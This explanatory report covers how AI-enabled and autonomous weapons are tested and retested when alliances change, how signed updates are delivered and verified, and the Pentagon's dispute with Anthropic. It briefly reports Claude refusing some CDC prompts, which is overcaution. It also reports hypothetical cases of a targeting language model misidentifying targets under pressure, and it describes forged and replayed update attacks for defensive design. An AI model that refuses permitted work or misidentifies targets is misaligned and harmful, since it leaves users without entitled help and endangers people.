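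An operating state describes what the system is doing. A simple battery might have four: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and firing. There are 12 possible moves between them. If engineers add a fifth state for a friendly aircraft that seems to be attacking, there are 20. One of the eight new moves goes straight from the new state to firing without approval, and testers would need to show that the software never makes it. The Department of Defense says that changes to these moves may require a new operational test of the whole system.

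Changing one line in an allegiance table adds no operating state, so a programme might retest the system only lightly. But the directive also requires monitoring for changes in the "operational environment" that call for more testing. A coup or treaty surely qualifies, so a weapon may need a new test when nearby aircraft change sides, even if nobody has altered its software.

Some changes also require new approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. This applies, for example, when the new set of targets differs so substantially from the approved one that the original approval doesn't cover it. Adding a former ally's aircraft to an autonomous weapon's targets might require new approval, but removing a new ally's aircraft probably would not.

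Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review but still need retesting, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. Many air defences would fall into these groups. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If a force relaxed such a policy in a crisis, it could move a weapon into a category that needs senior approval, even with no change to the software.

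In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so retesting should still go ahead. The 2026 defence act includes a section on notification of these waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

The directive's most useful provision for a change of allegiance requires testers to confirm, before any change happens, that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A programme could meet this requirement by simulating a defection and timing how long its staff take to produce a corrected, tested version of the AI.

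But the directive does not cover cyber systems, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A target database or a program that proposes targets can therefore fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The retesting rule would then apply to the kind of system involved in the Minab strike, where the errors had nothing to do with the missile.

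On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July Just Security described the update as still pending. A new edition could keep the 2023 testing rules, loosen them or extend them to targeting software.

### Faster fielding and a smaller test office

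When the White House issued its order, the Pentagon already had guidance on testing AI. In December 2024 it had published a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, ordinary crews use a system under realistic conditions. A guidebook on developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults earlier, followed in February 2025.

The 2026 memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing. It gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and calls for an AI test range if funds allow. The White House also wants contracts or other measures to prevent companies from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier quietly replaces a model, the earlier test results are out of date.

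Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. It listed testing and certification among possible obstacles to rapid deployment and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the strategy implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

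Thirty days could be enough for a well-prepared tester. Running 3,000 stored cases through a new model in that time means 100 a day, far fewer than a computer can handle. Writing the cases and watching how crews use the model take much longer. A force could meet the deadline with a serious test if it wrote its alliance questions and expected answers before the model appeared. If it started on release day, it would probably have to miss the deadline or give up the serious test.

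AI is also likely to write more of the updates. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that new Pentagon guidance on such work took effect on 8 September. If one model writes both an update and its tests, both may contain the same misreading of the order. Someone who has seen the order but not the new code should write the tests.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office best placed to challenge a hurried test, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that many of its functions were redundant and not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cuts did not end testing, because the armed services still run their own tests. But under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E sets standards for retesting, decides what data programmes collect after fielding and directs extra tests of new operating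 states. It also reported the F-35 laboratory's shortcomings to Congress, and a service might be reluctant to report such problems in its own programme.

### Whether to field first and test later

Air Force staff normally check that new mission data works with ground crews' support equipment before they release it. In an emergency, the Department of the Air Force has them field the data first and run those checks afterwards. This exception does not cancel the laboratory test or apply to the main flight software. It makes sense because a false fault message on a maintenance tool is a much smaller problem than a jammer that does not recognise an enemy missile's new guidance signal, which puts aircrews' lives at risk on every flight without the update.

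A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to object to a rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. A force that rushes out an update to protect a new ally could therefore lose that ally through a single mistake. The risk is plausible, but the letter cites no incident.

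A small data update can cause great damage, as happened in civilian cyber defence in July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of detection data, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bug in the company's automated checker had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but many computers had to be repaired by hand. Mission data and watchlists are also data files, so a force should not assume that they are safer to change than code.

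Whether to wait for testing to finish depends on the chance of a fault in the new file and on how well crews can protect themselves in the meantime. Suppose, using invented figures, that the northern battery will meet 30 of the new ally's aircraft during the last three days of testing. With the old file and no restrictions on firing, one encounter in ten would end in a wrongful attack. Restrictions would prevent nine out of ten of these attacks. The new file has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fault that is just as dangerous as using the old file without restrictions.

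| Choice | Expected wrongful attacks in three days |
|---|---|
| Keep the old file, with no restrictions | 3 |
| Keep the old file, with restrictions | 0.3 |
| Load the new file now and lift the restrictions | 0.15 |
| Load the new file now and keep the restrictions until testing ends | 0.015 |

Loading the new file early and lifting the restrictions is better than waiting with the restrictions in place only if the chance of a fault is below 10 per cent. Loading it early and keeping the restrictions is better than either, provided that they work equally well against faults in the new file. They might not, because an order to hold fire on the neighbour's aircraft would not protect an airliner that the new file wrongly marks as hostile. The interim order should therefore require a person's approval for every engagement where there is time to get it. Restrictions also slow the response to a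 real attack, which the table does not take into account.

An update that only removes permission to attack can reasonably be released after a short test, as long as the battery keeps its alarms and its right of self-defence. An update that adds a new enemy should go through the full sequence of tests, for the same reason that it needs senior approval. Crews can still respond to hostile conduct while that testing continues.

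### Review after deployment

Some faults will appear only in use. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, argues that armed forces should keep assessing an AI system after fielding it and use what they learn in later decisions. In one of his hypothetical cases, drones pass tests that include typical regional clothing, but in the field they kill several civilians because a traditional pattern, seen from a particular angle, confuses their software. In another, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a language model urgently, which leads the model to favour speed over accuracy and misidentify targets.

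Kwik accepts that the first failure in such cases may have been impossible to foresee, and concentrates on preventing the next one. In the drone example, several platoons had similar incidents. Each could have seen its own as a freak accident, but an office that received all the reports might have noticed the pattern after the second incident. Kwik does not present the approach as new or as a legal duty, and says the main difficulty is applying it consistently under operational pressure.

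Review of this kind comes too late for the first victims, and it depends on somebody noticing the error. If a system labels an enemy reconnaissance aircraft as friendly, the aircraft may photograph a base and leave without anyone learning of the mistake. If a crew destroys a friendly vehicle that the system called hostile, and nobody examines the wreck, the log will record a success. Engineers who later retrain the system on that log would teach it to repeat the mistake.

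A period without known errors is weak evidence that a system has no rare ones. A battery that assesses ten aircraft a day assesses 300 in a month, so a month without a known error provides no more evidence than 300 clean trials, and perhaps less, because many of those aircraft will be the same airliners on the same routes. An enemy who has found a way to pass as friendly may also wait until the first day of a war to use it.

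Staff can find more errors by looking for them before anyone is hurt. They can examine every case where an operator overrode the system, and check a random sample of "friend" labels against flight plans and the ally's own records. At Kwik's hypothetical drone unit, they could review near misses as well as deaths. Staff can connect an error with the update that caused it only if each report includes the version that was running at the time, which may differ from the one headquarters sent.

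## Delivering updates and proving which version is running

Suppose the northern battery's new file, library 15, has passed its tests. It marks the neighbour's aircraft as friendly, where library 14 marked them as hostile. Headquarters now has to deliver it to 200 units and find out which of them are actually using it, because the restrictions on firing have to stay in place until the units are using the new file.

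### Signing and sending the file

The reprogramming centre signs the file before sending it. A program computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single character, and the centre combines the hash with a secret key to make a digital signature. Every unit has a matching public key, which can check a signature but not make one. If an enemy changes one label on the way, the hash no longer matches the signature and the unit's loading equipment rejects the file.

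A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are correct or safe. The SolarWinds hackers inserted their code before the company signed its updates, so the updates passed customers' signature checks. For a change of allegiance, the equipment could require two signatures, one from the reprogramming centre for the technical content and one from headquarters for the designation. Somebody who stole only one of the keys could not then change an enemy's designation to friend.

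The Department of the Air Force sends new mission data by email over SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, and posts it on a distribution system for units to download. For critical messages, staff must also speak to the unit so that someone there knows to fetch the files. Messages can arrive late or in the wrong order because of network congestion, local distribution rules or a unit's lack of access to the system. A unit might therefore receive permission to load a file before it has the file, or a correction before the version it corrects.

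### Authorised, loaded and running

The Air Force's implementation message authorises units to load a file but doesn't direct them to, and commands can issue a standing message that also covers later files. Units load the file on combat aircraft when the appropriate authority directs them to, and on training and test aircraft when this doesn't interfere with other work. A single wing can therefore have two versions on its flight line, and a headquarters that counts authorisations will overestimate how many aircraft have the new file.

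Once a unit has installed the file, it has 72 hours, or three duty days, to report this to its command and the reprogramming centre, with the start and stop times and any problems. This period begins only when the unit finishes, so no reporting deadline applies to a unit that hasn't installed the file. If a unit finishes on a Friday afternoon, the 72 hours end on Monday but the three duty days end on Wednesday. That delay may be acceptable when the update improves a jammer, but after a change of alliance it could keep the restrictions in place for days longer than necessary. Headquarters should treat any unit that hasn't reported as still running the old file.

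The report also depends on trusting the person who makes it, and a version number on a screen can be wrong. Equipment can give better proof through remote attestation. It computes the hash of the file in its memory, headquarters sends it a random number, and a protected chip signs that number together with the hash. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a correct answer and reuse it later.

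The hash can be correct while the program is still using an older copy it read before the update. After loading the update, the crew should restart the equipment, play it a recorded signal from the neighbour's fighter and check what the display shows. They should repeat the hash check at every start-up, since a technician may later replace a failed computer with a spare that still has library 14.

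For a language model, the check has to cover the parameters, prompt, document store and settings, because a change to any of them can alter an answer. A product name doesn't reliably show which version is running. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the general commercial model instead of one tailored for government.

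### Forged and replayed updates, and the way back

With a forged update, an enemy could make its own aircraft appear friendly, or make an ally's appear hostile so that the battery fires on them. An enemy could also replay an old update without forging anything. Suppose the neighbour leaves the alliance two years later and library 30 marks its aircraft as hostile again. Anyone who kept a copy of library 15 still has a validly signed file that marks those aircraft as friendly. To block replays, the equipment has to remember the highest version number it has accepted and refuse anything lower.

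That protection causes a problem when a new file is faulty and the crew need the old one back. If library 15 makes the display freeze, the equipment will reject library 14 as out of date. The centre can get around this by signing the old contents again as library 16, but then the equipment will label the neighbour's aircraft as hostile again. Library 16 should instead combine library 14's signal data with the new allegiance table, which is possible only if the two are separate files.

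Crews also need to be able to restore an earlier version without help from headquarters. After the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, many computers crashed before they could receive the fix. Equipment with two storage areas can keep the working version in one while it tries the new version in the other, and switch back if the new version fails to start. An officer on site should have to approve any other return to an old version. A return to library 14 should also reinstate the order to hold fire on the neighbour's aircraft.

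### Units out of contact

A submarine on patrol or a battery with a broken link may miss the update. A slow radio link can still deliver it if the change is small. At 75 bits a second, sending a whole library of 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, would take more than 12 days. One changed line in the allegiance table, with its signature, might come to 1,500 bits and take 20 seconds.

If a treaty has a known start date, headquarters can load the change before the unit leaves and set it to take effect at the right minute. But the governments may postpone the treaty and be unable to tell the unit. It is safer to load an instruction that, from that date, stops attacks on the neighbour's aircraft on status alone but keeps tracking them and keeps the right of self-defence. This does little harm if the treaty is postponed, while still preventing the worst mistake if it starts on time.

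If a change comes without warning, somebody may have to carry the file to the unit on a drive. The signature protects the file on the journey, but the drive could also contain malicious software, so the unit should read it on a separate device that accepts only signed files. Until the courier arrives, headquarters should list the unit as running library 14 and ask the new ally to keep its aircraft out of the unit's range.

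### When 180 of 200 units have changed

Suppose 180 units have loaded library 15 and 20 still have library 14. Two units chosen at random disagree if the first has the new file and the second has the old one, or the reverse:

chance of disagreement = (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 18 per cent

Counting the actual pairs gives almost the same answer, since 180 × 20 = 3,600 of the 19,900 pairs are mixed, or 18.1 per cent. A mismatch is more likely in larger groups. If five units defend one area, the chance that they don't all have the same version is about 41 per cent.

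| Units with the new file | Chance that two units disagree |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 180 | 18% |
| 198 | 2% |
| 200 | 0% |

Systems disagree most when half of them have the update, so a rollout that stalls midway causes more confusion than one that has barely started. Fighters and helicopters over Iraq in 1994 used different Mode I codes in the same airspace, although each crew thought its own code was correct.

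Software companies usually prefer a staged rollout, in which a few machines receive the update first and engineers watch for faults. The alternative is to send every unit the update in an inactive state, then have all units activate it at the same moment. The table compares the two, assuming that a staged rollout adds 20 units each morning for ten days and that two units miss the simultaneous activation.

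| | Staged rollout | Common switching time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two units disagree | 33% on average over the ten days | 0% before the switch, 2% after it |
| Units exposed to a fault that appears on the first day | 20 | 198 |
| Main requirement | Somebody must watch the first units closely | Units need the file in advance and accurate clocks |

A force can get most of both benefits by splitting the update in two. It first rolls out the new software and signal data in stages, leaving every designation unchanged, and stops if the first 20 units have trouble. Once the software works on all the units, they switch the allegiance table together. After a coup there may be no time for this, and a spoken order to hold fire has to serve until the table is switched.

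The 18 per cent figure gives all pairs equal weight, but two batteries a thousand kilometres apart rarely assess the same aircraft. If the 20 late units are all in another region, the batteries on the northern border all agree. If they are scattered along the border, aircraft will keep passing between units that label them differently. Headquarters should therefore update neighbouring batteries together. Units that share tracks should also send the library version with each label, so that a battery with library 15 can recognise "hostile, library 14" as an old judgement about the new ally.

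### Taking back what a former friend holds

If the neighbour leaves the alliance, it still has the IFF keys, radio codes and threat data that the allies shared with it. Headquarters can replace the keys, but if everyone uses the same one, all 200 units need a new key. If the neighbour had its own key, headquarters can cancel that key alone, although the cancellation still has to reach every unit that checks replies.

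Replacing a key can endanger the force's own aircraft. Suppose 30 friendly aircraft have not yet received the new key, and all 60 of the neighbour's fighters still have the old one. If they all fly equally often, only one in three replies using the old key comes from a friend. A crew cannot accept such a reply as proof that an aircraft is friendly, but if it ignores these replies, the 30 friendly aircraft will seem not to have answered. Commanders could ground those aircraft until they have the new key, or send them through corridors where crews can identify them by other means.

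Short-lived keys limit how long a defector can use one, without anyone having to issue an order. If a defection is equally likely at any moment, a key that lasts a day stays useful to the defector for 12 hours on average, and one that lasts 30 days stays useful for 15 days. But a unit that is out of contact when its key expires can no longer prove that it is friendly, so the right lifetime depends on how long units normally go without a delivery.

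New keys may not be enough if an enemy has the equipment. In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan, where Japanese and American specialists took it apart. Popular accounts say that the Soviet Union then had to replace IFF equipment across its forces. This is plausible, but Soviet secrecy makes it hard to know how large the replacement was or how much of it the defection caused. A well-designed system stays secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the current key. If Soviet IFF depended partly on the secrecy of its circuits, changing the keys would not have made it secure again.

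Nobody can take back data that a former friend has already read. If the neighbour has seen the signal library, it knows which of its radar modes the battery can recognise and can avoid using them. After the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, the same applied to any signal files in captured jammers. The practical response is to change tactics and jamming methods, using a record made beforehand of exactly what each partner received.

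### Relying on the United States for mission data

Even a country on good terms with its supplier can depend on it for every correction. Other countries that fly the F-35 rely on mission data built at Eglin Air Force Base, where Britain and Australia share one laboratory and Norway and Italy share another.

The arrangement gives small air forces access to far more intelligence about foreign radars than they could collect alone. But a partner may be unable to relabel a country's radars if Washington disagrees or has more urgent work. In March 2025 European politicians worried publicly that the F-35 might have a "kill switch", which the Pentagon's F-35 office denied. Even without a kill switch, a partner could be left with outdated designations, because an aircraft can fly normally with a library that nobody has updated for a year.

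Ukraine's F-16s may be an example of this slower failure. In 2024 an American squadron reprogrammed their jamming pods using data from Denmark and Norway. In early March 2025, while the United States was withholding military aid and intelligence from Ukraine, Forbes reported that American support for the jammers had stopped as well. American officials had announced the wider pause, but the report about the jammers is less well established. If support did stop, the pods would have kept working against the Russian radars they already recognised, but become less useful as Russia changed its signals. The United States agreed to resume aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, so a brief gap may have done little damage.

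A buyer can reduce this dependence by negotiating the right to edit its own allegiance table, even if the supplier keeps control of the signal data. It can also train its own programmers and keep a recent, tested copy of everything on its own territory. Building a whole national library would cost much more, and it might be worse than the American one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon depends on the companies that supply its AI. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warned that private ownership of this software limits the military's view of how it works. In 2025 the Army called a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril a "black box" because it could not tell whether unauthorised users had access to the system's applications and data. The Army has apparently dealt with that problem.

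The dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. The company allowed most military uses of Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused the clause on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

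The war with Iran began a day later, with Claude in use inside the Maven targeting system. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. The military therefore had to plan how to remove Claude while relying on it to help choose targets. Any replacement would behave differently and need its own tests.

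The Pentagon's case rested on a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael later added that the company had expected the Pentagon to call for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception to the limits.

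Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that account, the Pentagon objected less to limits on these two uses than to a company setting them.

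Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for the prohibited uses. It said it had never objected to any particular operation and had told the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection to the one in question. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In the California court, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence about how it delivers models. According to that evidence, once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and a new version replaces it completely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each version before approving it for use. The government backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

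Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
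| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its criticism and broken the procedural rules | The company can influence how Claude works, whatever its motive |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but not that it could impose such broad penalties. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company to say "we are very close here" on a contract, and the government later discussed working with it on a newer model.

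The appeals court in Washington had already declined to suspend the other designation in April. It was reluctant to take over "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the court also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them "or updates to them".

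Updates mattered to the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic. The company said it had no kill switch, but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every possible use of Claude.

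Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, takes a similar view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling could be used to coerce other suppliers.

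The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the laws define the risk differently. The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but its own ruling leaves the second designation in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably grant it. The government had also appealed against an earlier order in the California case, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief.

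Both courts' technical points can be true. A supplier that cannot change a model after delivery still decides what goes into the next version, and a force that refuses that version keeps a model whose information about alliances becomes more outdated every month. Any company that sells closed models has this influence, so switching to another one would leave the Pentagon dependent on the new supplier. The Pentagon can limit this dependence by testing every version, keeping the last approved one ready to run, and having a second supplier's model tested for the same work. Tests may miss a rare or hidden fault, so the Pentagon has a fair reason to care whether it trusts a supplier. Disagreements about permitted uses are easier to handle, because the two sides can settle them in the contract before anyone connects the model to a targeting system.
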